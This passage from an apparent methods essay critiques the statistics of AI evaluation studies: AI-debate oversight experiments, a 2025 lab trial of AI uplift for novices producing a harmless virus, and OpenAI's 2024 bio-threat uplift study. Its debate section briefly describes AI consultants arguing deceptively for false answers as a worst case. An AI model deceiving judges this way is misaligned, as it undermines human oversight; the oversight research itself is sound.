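The cluster bootstrap needs fewer assumptions. If a study has 24 questions, a computer draws 24 of them at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps every judgement on each question it draws. It recalculates the result, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Researchers can resample judges as well. The method works poorly with few clusters. Ten questions, for example, give a poor estimate of how much questions vary, and the intervals tend to be too narrow.

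### Debates about stories

Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two experiments in 2022. In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, judges read one argument for each of two answers. *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions* added a round of counter-arguments. In both experiments, judges who read arguments did not do significantly better than judges who saw none. Ignoring clustering usually makes results look too precise, so it probably doesn't explain the two null results. The task design is a more likely explanation. Judges could skim the story for 90 seconds, and Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, suspect that judges learned enough from skimming to pay little attention to the arguments.

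Michael and colleagues took questions from the same collection but hid the stories, so judges saw only the arguments and short quotations the debaters chose. Judges could also ask questions and decide when to stop. The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, were 12 student debaters, six members of the research team and one master's student. They completed 413 sessions, including 154 debates and 96 consultancies in which people played the advisers. Judges were right in 84% of these debates and 74% of these consultancies.

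A proportion test, which treats the 250 sessions as independent, gave p = 0.04. That result corresponds to 130 correct verdicts in debate and 71 in consultancy. One fewer correct verdict in debate would have raised the p-value to 0.06, and a design effect of only 1.07 would have raised it above 0.05.

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their sessions were not independent, because they used several questions per story, held some debates more than once and changed the mix of participants over time. One of their two checks compared the variation in correctness among sessions on the same question with the variation among all sessions. If some questions were much harder than others, sessions on the same question should have varied less than sessions overall, and they did not. This is mildly reassuring, but with an average of about 1.5 sessions per question, the check could easily have missed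 a real difference.

The other check was a mixed model that gave each judge a general level of skill and a separate adjustment for each set-up. Judges differed in accuracy, and the best two were right in all 36 debates they judged between them. In this model, the advantage of debate was still significant, but only just (p = 0.0487). The model had no term for the question or the story, so it accounts only for clustering by judge.

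The timing of the sessions is a bigger weakness. Michael and colleagues started collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop the consultancy baseline until June. By then judges had months of practice with debate and little with consultancy, and some of the participants had changed. Adjusting for who the judges were in a statistical model does not make up for the lack of random assignment between set-ups.

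In the same study, judges assessing GPT-4 were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. Even without adjusting for clustering, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 15 percentage points in favour of consultancy to 11 in favour of debate.

Khan and colleagues found a clear advantage for debate over consultancy with AI debaters. They used GPT-4 Turbo and selected the most persuasive of 16 draft arguments. They recruited 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well the judges agreed with each other and explained their decisions. The main test had 47 questions and 953 judgements, or about 45 per judge. Accuracy was 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy. The difference was significant when judges only read a transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions (p = 0.048).

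This design was much better balanced. Every set-up had a similar number of judgements from each judge and on each question, so differences in skill and difficulty largely cancel. Balancing does not remove the variation in how much debate helps from question to question. If the standard deviation of that benefit were 20 points, the interval for the overall 10-point advantage would widen from about 5–15 points to about 3–17, which still excludes zero. For judges who could ask questions, the p-value was 0.048. If that came from a test that treats judgements as independent, almost any such variation would push it above 0.05.

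Before the main test, Khan and colleagues spent five weeks on seven smaller experiments to refine the prompts, the models and the length of the arguments. Each had 16 or 32 questions, and together they produced 2,362 judgements. Every experiment, including the main one, used new questions, which reduces the risk that the set-up worked only on the questions used to develop it. Debate beat consultancy in every experiment that included both, and accuracy with debate transcripts stayed between 86% and 92%. These consistent results are better evidence that the finding extends to other questions than a small p-value from one set of 47 questions. They are weaker evidence that it extends to other judges, because the same small pool took part throughout.

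The comparison with unaided judges is less well controlled because that experiment used a different set of questions, 24 rather than the 47 in the main test. Differences in question difficulty therefore do not cancel out, and both sets need the full design effect. Even with that adjustment, the gap between 60% and 88% is large enough for its interval to exclude zero. With a correlation of 0.2 in both sets, the interval would run from about 17 to 39 points.

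Khan and colleagues also combined several judges' verdicts on the same question, giving more weight to confident ones. With six votes, accuracy in debate was as high as 98%. Each question now counts as one observation, so 98% means about 46 right out of 47, with an interval from roughly 89% to almost 100%.

### Debates about facts

Two later experiments used factual claims on which judges could already have an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical, judged 121 claims about the disease. They questioned GPT-4o advisers over three rounds, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Their accuracy was 70.1% after debate and 60.0% after consultancy (p < 0.01).

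Using 121 claims was a good choice, because it meant fewer than four judgements per claim in each set-up. If the correlation were 0.2 within claims and 0.05 within judges, the design effect would be about 1.9, and a simple test of the 10-point gap would still give a p-value of about 0.02. But differences between judges may not fully cancel. Participants completed an average of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates, which implies that only about 51 of the 68 participants contributed debates to the analysis.

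The researchers also fitted mixed models with a term for each participant but none for each claim, and used one to examine whether debate helped some judges more than others. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views (p < 0.01) and 4.7 points among sceptics (p = 0.2). A direct test of the difference between the groups gave p = 0.13, so the experiment does not establish that debate helps one group more. Allowing for differences between claims could weaken the evidence further.

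Carro and colleagues gave each judge a single debate or consultancy, so their data had no clustering by judge. In the main debate arm, 92 people chose between two statements about scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Nineteen people switched to the correct answer and four switched away from it, so accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. McNemar's test compares only these two groups, because people who keep the same answer do not affect the change in accuracy. The p-value was 0.028 after adjustment for the number of tests in the study.

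Some clustering remains, because the claims came from only ten topics, with about nine judges per topic. A design effect of about 1.15 would be enough to raise the adjusted p-value above 0.05. Carro and colleagues measured a within-topic correlation of at most 0.04 for AI judges. A correlation of 0.04 among people's changes of mind would give a design effect of 1.3. The evidence that debate improved on people's first answers is therefore good, but less secure than it appears from the p-value.

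In another arm, 89 people read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a different claim from the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first claim and 58.4% on the second. Because the two questions differed, Carro and colleagues could not pair the answers, so they tested the second figure against guessing. The reported p-value of 1.0 is adjusted for many tests, and would be about 0.14 without the adjustment. They also resampled whole topics, which gave an interval of 49% to 67%, slightly narrower than the 48% to 69% from treating the 89 people as independent. Either topic had little effect on accuracy, or ten topics were too few for resampling to work well. The data are compatible with Carro and colleagues' suggestion that the benefit of debate carried over to related claims, but also with no benefit.

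Carro and colleagues handled another kind of clustering well. Some judges discussed the debate in groups of two to four before giving a final answer. People in the same room influence each other, so the analysis in effect counted each room as one observation. It added up the changes in correct answers within each room, then repeatedly flipped the signs of these totals at random to see how large an overall change chance alone would produce. Accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before discussion to 62.2% after it.

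### What debate is compared with

Even an analysis that handles clustering perfectly can mislead readers if they misunderstand the baseline. The four experiments that compared debate with consultancy also give some idea of how judges did without help.

| Experiment | Without help | With consultancy | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
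| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 63% (debate), 61% (consultancy) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41% (debate), 51% (consultancy) | 49% | 58% |

Debate beat consultancy by 9 or 10 points every time, but its advantage over no help ranged from about 7 points to 34. In the story experiments, judges began with almost no information and the consultant had to quote from the text, so even a consultant who might be lying was useful. On factual claims, consultancy left people slightly less accurate than before. Among people with mainstream views on COVID-19, accuracy rose by 6.9 points with debate and fell by 7.5 points with consultancy. About half of debate's 15-point advantage over consultancy in that group therefore came from consultancy making people less accurate.

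Prior belief is a natural baseline for a question about changing minds, but if judges start below chance, their accuracy can rise even when the arguments don't help. The judges in Carro and colleagues' main debate arm started at 41%, so guessing again after the debate would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. Their switching pattern is evidence against that explanation. After debate, 35% of the judges who had been wrong changed their answer, compared with 11% of those who had been right. After consultancy, the figures were 41% and 44%, so judges switched often but were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one.

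The same result looks weaker against other baselines. A final accuracy of 53 out of 92 is not significantly better than guessing. It is 9 points higher than the final accuracy with consultancy, but the interval for that difference runs from −6 to +24 points. The evidence that debate improved on these judges' initial beliefs is much stronger than the evidence that it made them reliable.

Debate's advantage over consultancy also depends on the rule that the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges were right in about 84% of sessions with a truthful consultant and 37% of sessions with an untruthful one, which average to the reported 60%. If the consultant had argued for the truth 70% of the time, and judges had reacted in the same way, consultancy would have matched debate. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the human consultants would have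 had to argue for the truth about 86% of the time. These figures are rough because judges would probably trust a more truthful consultant more.

There is good reason to have consultants argue for the false answer half the time. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case, in which an AI system trained to please people argues for falsehoods as skilfully as for truths. The equal split also gives researchers as many cases of deception as of honesty to study. But results from an equal split are a poor guide to how debate would compare with an ordinary AI system that is usually right.

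*Confirmation bias* examined that more ordinary situation. Its first study recruited 192 people and gave them questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and they could discuss each question with it. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. A person who always deferred to the model would score 75%, compared with 50% in a standard consultancy, so the baseline was much harder to beat. The researchers chose the sample size to give 85% power to detect an advantage of 0.2 standard deviations for people working with the model over the model alone.

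Reading both arguments improved accuracy on questions that the model got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. The net effect depends heavily on how often the model is right. Suppose an oversight method raises accuracy by 9 points when the model is wrong and lowers it by 3 points when the model is right. If the model is right 75% of the time, the two effects cancel. The same method would raise accuracy by 3 points in an experiment where the model is right half the time. An oversight method can therefore succeed in a consultancy-style test and give no overall gain in ordinary use, although it might still be worth having if the model's errors were the dangerous cases.

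A second study let people check GPT-4's answers online, with or without guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. The researchers also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model had beaten both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. The researchers suggest that people may have answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This would produce a better score than either could achieve alone, even if nobody had learned to spot the model's mistakes, and the advantage would shrink as models became able to answer everything their judges could.

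### Few people, many tasks

In 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could, with an interval from about 2% to 39%. Comparing each programmer's work with and without AI allowed so small a group to produce a significant result, but it does not remove differences in how AI affects each programmer. If these effects had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the estimated average for programmers in general would have a standard error of at least 7.5 points with 16 people, however many tasks each one did. In February 2026, METR described a different problem in its follow-up. Some programmers would not take part if they might have to work without AI, and 30%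 to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. AI would probably have helped most with the missing people and tasks, so METR warned that its new estimates were likely to understate how much AI speeds programmers up.

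## Choosing the outcome: the 153-person laboratory trial of 2025

A trial of 150 people can have good power on one outcome and very little on another. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues illustrates this, because they analysed the same participants' work in several ways and published the results of each analysis.

### The design and the main outcome

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices came to a laboratory for 39 sessions of four hours. After everyone had four hours of training in using language models, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 of them to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with both the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants then worked alone on five tasks: a warm-up in basic technique, three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and producing a harmless virus) and a measurement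 exercise. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each result came from, so their expectations about AI could not influence the scores.

The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks, a composite outcome that combines several results. Requiring every component makes the outcome rarer, whereas composites in medical trials often count any of several events, such as a heart attack or a stroke, which makes the outcome more common.

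Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that it made this choice because a person who fails at any one of the three tasks cannot build a virus from start to finish. That is a good reason, since success at a single task could be the kind of narrow outcome that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against, one that is easy to score but misses the ability in question. But the composite outcome would be informative only if enough participants succeeded at all three tasks.

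### The sample-size calculation

Hong and colleagues began with a guess for each task. They assumed that without AI, 53% of people would succeed at cell culture, 58.5% at cloning and 42% at virus production. If success at one task had no connection with success at another, multiplying these figures would give 13% for all three. But people who do well at one task often do well at the next, so the researchers assumed a correlation of 0.40 between cell culture and virus production. The chance of succeeding at both is then

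0.53 × 0.42 + 0.40 × √(0.53 × 0.47 × 0.42 × 0.58) ≈ 0.32,

and multiplying by 0.585 for cloning gives 18.8%. The same steps for the AI arm give about 39%, close to the 40.4% that Hong and colleagues obtained from simulations.

They planned a one-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power. The required distance is therefore 1.645 + 1.282 standard errors, and the sample-size formula gives

(1.645 + 1.282)² × [0.188 × 0.812 + 0.404 × 0.596] / 0.216² ≈ 72

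people per arm. A slightly different version, which pools the two arms to estimate chance variation under the assumption of no effect, gives their figure of 75. They aimed for 160 people to allow for dropouts.

### Nine successes

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62 and a one-sided p-value of 0.759. One more success in the AI arm would have made the two rates almost identical.

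| Task | Assumed without AI | Assumed with AI | Observed without AI | Observed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The researchers' assumption about how well people without AI would do at cell culture was almost exactly right, but the other two tasks were far harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. The researchers also expected AI to help most with cloning and least with cell culture. In fact, people with AI did slightly worse than those without it at cloning and had their largest lead in cell culture.

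This is a floor effect. When a task is so hard that almost everyone in both arms fails, the outcome is the same for someone who nearly succeeded and someone who never started. AI could have helped many of the 73 people in the AI arm who failed, without changing the primary outcome.

Active Site explains the low completion rate by saying that the chance of succeeding at all three tasks is the product of the chances for each. That would be true if the tasks were independent, but multiplying the observed rates without AI gives only 1.2%, or about one person. Five people completed all three because the same people tended to do well at several tasks. This was partly due to the trial's rules, which required participants to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production.

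With five successes in the internet arm, at least 13 people with AI would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant, which is 2.6 times the rate without AI. To detect a doubling from 6.6% with the planned 90% power, the trial would have needed

(1.645 + 1.282)² × [0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868] / 0.066² ≈ 350

people per arm, more than four times as many as it had.

The choice of outcome affects the required sample size even more when the gain is smaller. Detecting a 1.25-fold increase in the success rate takes about 210 people per arm if 55% succeed without AI, as in cell culture, but about 4,300 per arm if only 6.6% do.

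The trial still ruled out the 21.6-point gain in completion rate that Hong and colleagues had designed it to detect, since the interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. It did not rule out the ratio of completion rates they had assumed, a little over 2, because doubling a rate of 6.6% adds 6.6 points, which is within the interval.

### What forecasters expected

Forecasters shared the researchers' optimism. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the completion rates before the results were known. The median forecasts from these 77 people were 12% without AI and 27% with it. If those had been the true rates, the trial would have had about 77% power, which is less than planned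 but still respectable.

The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, while the virologists predicted 30% and 40%. These groups are small, so the ranking is only suggestive. But a trial planned on the superforecasters' figures would have needed about 280 people per arm, and the actual sample would have given it about 45% power. These forecasts would have been useful during planning, but Active Site did not contact the forecasting team until August 2025, in the trial's final weeks.

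### Power calculated after a trial

After the trial, Hong and colleagues calculated that it had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 on the primary outcome and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. From a starting rate of 6.6%, those odds ratios mean rises to about 12% and 17%, respectively. The power estimates are somewhat high because the researchers analyzed the result itself with a stricter test, Fisher's exact test, which had roughly 24% and 58% power.

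Hong and colleagues calculated power after the data were in, using effect sizes they chose themselves and the success rate from the internet arm, which showed how hard the tasks were. Statisticians often condemn power calculations made at this stage, but they mainly object to those that use the effect estimated from the same data. The World Bank's *Why ex-post power using estimated effect sizes is bad* recommends the approach Hong and colleagues took, because data from the control group can correct a bad planning assumption.

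The circular version uses the estimated effect instead. This gives "observed power", which adds nothing to the p-value. Hoenig and Heisey (2001) showed in *The Abuse of Power* that in a simple one-sided test, a p-value of exactly 5% always gives an observed power of 50%, and a larger p-value always gives less. In this trial, people with AI did slightly worse, so observed power would be about 2%. It would be essentially the same in a trial with a hundred times as many people and the same p-value, so observed power cannot show whether a trial was too small.

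Schmidt (2025), in *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*, gives two hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occur in two groups. Both have a p-value of 0.71 and an observed power of 7%. One has an interval from 0.39 to 1.91, which is too wide to show whether there is a meaningful effect. The other has an interval from 0.99 to 1.01, which rules out any effect large enough to matter.

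Observed power is also unstable because it is calculated from the estimated effect and carries all of that estimate's noise, as Gelman (2018) points out in *Don't calculate post-hoc power using observed estimate of effect size*. In the World Bank post's simulation of 10,000 experiments, each with a true power of about 81%, observed power averaged only 30% among the experiments that missed significance. A researcher with one of those results could have wrongly blamed a good design.

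Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) criticizes researchers for accepting any power calculation made before a study while distrusting any made after it. This trial supports that criticism, because the 90% power calculated in advance relied on guesses about task difficulty, and the 36% calculated afterwards was much closer to the truth.

The later figure is itself uncertain, because the 6.6% rate comes from five people. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%, which would put the power for an odds ratio of 2 between about 20% and 50% on the more generous calculation. Power was low across that range. The power calculation explains why the interval is wide and helps researchers plan the next trial, but it does not show which effects the data support. Hoenig and Heisey argue that once researchers have a confidence interval, power calculations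 add nothing to interpreting the result.

### The same people, measured in other ways

Hong and colleagues also analyzed outcomes that more people achieved and measures of partial progress. They chose some of these analyses before unblinding (learning who had been in which arm) and added others later.

| Analysis | Planned before unblinding? | Result with AI compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
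| All three core tasks | Yes, as the primary outcome | 5.2% and 6.6% (P = 0.759) |
| Cell culture | Yes, as a secondary outcome | 68.8% and 55.3% (P = 0.059) |
| Cell culture among people who kept attending | Yes, as a supporting analysis | 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025) |
| Time to success at cell culture | Yes, as an exploratory analysis | 6 days sooner (P = 0.02) |
| Ordered steps within four tasks | Not listed as planned | Higher with AI at 21 of 22 steps |
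| Bayesian model of all five tasks | No | Risk ratio 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The results look better for AI further down the table. More sensitive measures may have picked up a real benefit that the primary outcome missed, but the three cell-culture results come from the same people doing the same task, so they are not three separate pieces of evidence.

Only cell culture avoided a floor effect, since more than half of each arm succeeded. The p-value for the difference between arms was just above 0.05 with Fisher's exact test, and would have been 0.042 with the simpler test that the researchers had first registered. None of the other tasks showed a significant difference. Active Site argues that differences were easier to detect in single tasks because their success rates were closer to 50%, but among the core tasks this was true only of cell culture, as the rates for cloning and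 virus production were all below 20%.

Treating a single task as the outcome assumes that progress on it matters even if the person fails at the others. It also leaves the reason for any difference between arms unclear, because participants chose what to work on and the tasks became available at different times. If people with AI finished cell culture sooner, for instance, they would have had longer to attempt virus production, so a higher success rate on that task would not prove that AI had helped with it directly. Comparing the arms is still a fair way to measure what access to AI changed over the eight weeks.

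### Who counts in the analysis

The higher rates among people who kept attending correspond to a slightly different estimand. An estimand is a precise statement of the quantity a study is trying to estimate. It specifies the people, the conditions being compared, the outcome, the measure of the effect, and how the analysis treats events such as dropping out.

The primary estimand was the difference in completion rates between everyone assigned to AI and everyone assigned to the internet alone, whatever they did afterwards (an intention-to-treat analysis). Two people in the AI arm withdrew within 48 hours without using the models, and Hong and colleagues counted them in that arm as not succeeding. Four people in the internet arm admitted using AI occasionally. They stayed in that arm, and excluding them did not change any conclusion.

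A per-protocol analysis includes only people who followed the study's rules. In this trial, that meant attending at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finishing all five tasks early. A committee that did not know who had used AI decided who qualified, and 64 people remained in each arm. It is reasonable to ask how these participants did, because a determined attacker would not give up after a week.

Dropping people after randomization can make the arms less comparable. Suppose AI has no effect on success, and 40 of 76 people succeed in each arm. In the AI arm, 12 of the people who are failing get discouraged by bad advice and drop out, while everyone in the internet arm stays. The per-protocol success rates are then 40 out of 64 (62.5%) with AI and 40 out of 76 (52.6%) without it. AI appears to raise success by about ten percentage points only because some of the people who were failing with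 it are no longer counted.

There is no sign that this happened on a large scale in the trial. The rule removed 12 people from the internet arm and 13 from the AI arm, and those who remained had similar experience of biology in both. Two of the people removed from each arm had succeeded at cell culture. But similar numbers of dropouts don't prove that similar kinds of people left, and the p-value of 0.025 would have risen to about 0.07 if three more of the unsuccessful people in the AI arm had kept attending and still failed. The rule also let people qualify by finishing every task, so inclusion depended partly on success. Few people finished every task, so this can't have mattered much here, but the rule would be a poor choice for a trial in which many people might.

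The intention-to-treat result for cell culture is therefore the safer estimate of the effect of access to AI. The per-protocol result is supporting evidence that participants who persisted may have benefited at least as much.

### How quickly people succeeded

A pass-or-fail outcome doesn't distinguish success in the second week from success in the eighth. For cell culture, Hong and colleagues also compared the average number of days people went without succeeding, up to a limit of about 53 days. The average was 39.3 days in the internet arm and 33.3 in the AI arm, a difference of 6.0 days (interval 1.0 to 11.1). The average includes people who never succeeded, which avoids the problem of comparing only those who did.

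This measure uses more information than the final success rate, which helps explain why it reached significance when the success rate did not. The analysis includes people who leave early up to the point when they leave, but this requires an additional assumption that they would have gone on to succeed at the same rate as those who stayed. That is doubtful, because people who are doing badly may be more likely to leave. Similar numbers left each arm, so the assumption may have had little effect on the difference between arms.

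Participants could also work on several tasks at once, so succeeding sooner at cell culture could partly reflect choosing to concentrate on it. For the full set of core tasks, the difference was 0.1 days in the other direction (interval −1.3 to +1.5 days). That outcome had the same floor effect as before, since almost no one succeeded before the study ended.

### How far people got

Measuring partial progress is a more direct way to address a floor effect. Hong and colleagues had registered one intermediate milestone for each task. Participants with AI reached the milestone more often in three of the four main tasks and at almost the same rate in the fourth, but none of the differences was significant. Most milestones came late in the task, so much of the early progress still went unmeasured.

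The researchers then divided the four tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. A larger share of the AI arm reached each step, except the last one in cloning. Active Site's account reports 16 of 17 steps, with the same exception.

The 22 steps are far from independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through, and the same people did all the tasks. The evidence is therefore closer to four related comparisons than to 22 separate ones. If each step were an independent coin toss, a lead at 21 or more of the 22 would happen by chance about once in 180,000 trials, but it is more likely when the steps are related.

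An ordinal regression, a model for outcomes with a natural order, makes better use of these data. For each task, Hong and colleagues estimated one odds ratio for reaching a more advanced step. The probability that AI had a positive effect ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks. The regression assumes that AI multiplies the odds by the same amount at every step. That assumption looks wrong for cloning, where people with AI were ahead at the early steps and slightly behind at the end. According to the researchers, the AI models often gave incorrect sequences and materials for cloning, so AI may have helped people start the task without helping them finish it.

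Whether early progress matters depends on the threat. It matters more if people who get further in eight weeks would succeed with more time, which Hong and colleagues consider possible but did not test. An ordered scale would still be a strong candidate for the primary outcome of a repeat trial if the researchers fix the steps and the model in advance.

### Combining the tasks

Hong and colleagues added the last analysis, a Bayesian model that combined the five tasks, because the planned tests had so little power. The model accounts for clustering by giving each person a skill level.

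It also uses partial pooling, a compromise between assuming that AI has the same effect on every task and estimating each effect separately. The model estimates how much the effects vary between tasks and pulls each one towards the average, most strongly for tasks with the least data. For example, the apparent 1.58-fold gain on the measurement exercise came from only 13 successes, so the other tasks considerably influence the model's estimate for it.

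For the three core tasks together, the model gave a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The raw ratio was 0.79, so the model reversed the direction of the result. It could do so because nine completions carry little information compared with hundreds of results on single tasks. If the model's assumptions are sound, its estimate is better than the raw ratio.

The table's estimate of 1.42 is for a new task of a similar kind, and the model gives an 85.5% probability that AI would increase success on such a task. Both figures depend on treating the five tasks as random draws from a wider family of laboratory tasks, but Hong and colleagues chose them for their place in one workflow. Five tasks also provide little information about how much effects vary, so the prior can make a real difference.

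Hong and colleagues compared four versions of the model by how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Versions that allowed for individual skill did much better than those that did not. Partial pooling and separate effects for each task scored almost the same (−309.0 and −310.8), so the data give little support for choosing one over the other. All four versions gave broadly similar combined estimates, although their results for individual tasks differed.

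The intervals for the new task and the primary outcome both end at 2.62 by coincidence. The first is for the gain on a single task, and the second is for the gain in completing all three. Gains on single tasks can also compound. If AI raised success 1.42-fold on each of three independent tasks, people would be 2.9 times as likely to complete all of them.

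## Multiple comparisons and the choice of test: OpenAI's 2024 study

Hong and colleagues named a primary outcome before their laboratory trial, so readers knew which of the many results to judge the trial by. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a 100-person study with no primary outcome. OpenAI made dozens of comparisons, applied a strict correction for multiple comparisons and found no statistically significant effect. A critic replied that the correction was a mistake and that one simple test would have shown an effect.

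### How false positives accumulate

Suppose researchers run 20 tests of an AI system that has no effect. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly coming out non-significant. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false positive. This probability is called the family-wise error rate.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of a study with 12 outcomes and four subgroups. Testing every outcome in every subgroup takes 48 tests. If AI had no effect, researchers should expect two or three false positives, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 91%.

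Tests within one study are rarely independent, because the same people usually supply the data for many of them. False positives therefore tend to occur together. Twenty tests would still produce one false positive on average, but the chance of getting at least one would be lower than the 64% for independent tests.

### Three corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests a p-value must be below 0.0025 to count as significant. It works because the chance that at least one of several events happens can never exceed the sum of their separate chances, here 20 × 0.0025 = 5%. That limit holds however the tests are related. The correction reduces power, and when tests overlap heavily it is stricter than it needs to be.

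Here is how it compares with two alternatives on five invented p-values. Each method's column gives the threshold for that row.

| Task | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| D | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| E | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

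Without a correction, four of the five results are significant. With Bonferroni, only A is. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by five, the next smallest with 5% divided by four, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Under this method, A and B are significant. Holm's method limits the family-wise error rate just as Bonferroni does and never yields fewer significant results, so Bonferroni's main advantage is simplicity.

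The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It finds the largest p-value that meets its own threshold and declares that result and every result with a smaller p-value significant, here A, B and C. Its standard guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positive correlation. Researchers who use it to declare 20 findings at a 5% rate should expect about one to be false. The method is reasonable for mapping a broad pattern but a poor choice when a decision depends on a single finding.

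*Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) reports 25 tests for each outcome, one for each pairing of five human personality traits with five AI traits. Benjamini–Hochberg suited this study because the researchers wanted to describe the pattern of effects. They applied it within groups of related outcomes and rejected Bonferroni because it would have missed too many real effects.

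### One planned test

Researchers can also avoid the problem by naming one overall test in advance, such as a comparison of each person's average score across all tasks. A single test needs no correction, and averaging reduces noise. Suppose AI raises scores on each of five tasks by half a standard deviation, and scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.3. The standard deviation of a person's average is then

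√((1 + 4 × 0.3) / 5) ≈ 0.66

times that of a single score, so the same gain is worth 0.75 standard deviations of the average. With 25 people per arm, a one-sided test of the average has about 84% power. A test of any one task, with a Bonferroni correction for 50 comparisons, has less than 10%.

The average is a worse choice if AI helps with only one task. If it raised scores on that task by a standard deviation and did nothing for the other four, the overall test would have 28% power, while the corrected test of that task would have more than 60%. Researchers therefore need to decide beforehand which kind of effect they expect or fear.

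### What OpenAI did

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned 25 people from each cohort to use only the internet and the other 25 to use the internet and GPT-4, its leading model at the time. Everyone had up to five hours to complete five written research tasks in random order, one for each stage of creating a biological threat.

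The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version, and about 10% of their conversations included a refusal. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended. A larger gain among experts could therefore reflect their expertise, their version of the model or chance.

OpenAI used five metrics: accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and difficulty as rated by participants. Graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 scored the first three from 1 to 10. With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Average completeness was 0.82 points higher among experts and 0.41 points higher among students. Innovation scores were low in every group, and GPT-4 neither saved time nor made the tasks seem easier.

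Five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 comparisons. OpenAI ran one-sided t-tests with a Bonferroni threshold and found no significant differences. If it corrected for all 50 comparisons, each p-value had to be below 0.001. With 25 people per arm, an observed gain then had to exceed 0.9 standard deviations to be significant. OpenAI also ran Mann–Whitney tests, which compare the ranks of scores instead of their averages, and again found nothing significant. The result therefore did not depend on the t-test's assumptions, but the two tests were likely to agree at such a strict threshold.

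OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. It added in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and so had not corrected for multiple comparisons.

The footnote gives neither the p-value nor the cohort. If the corrected threshold was 0.001, the p-value was between 0.001 and 0.05, which could mean anything from strong evidence to a borderline result. If the footnote refers to the experts and a one-sided test, a p-value just under 0.05 would imply a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +1.9 points, and a p-value just above 0.001 would imply one from about 0.3 to 1.4. A gain of nearly 2 points on a ten-point scale would be hard to call mild, so the test could not support "at most".

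### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, argued in his newsletter that the Bonferroni correction was inappropriate. He wrote that it guards against fishing expeditions, in which researchers try many tests without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one works. He argued that OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis beforehand, that access to the model makes people more accurate. In his view, OpenAI had done the opposite of p-hacking (running many tests to make a weak result look significant) and under-reported a real effect, probably by accident.

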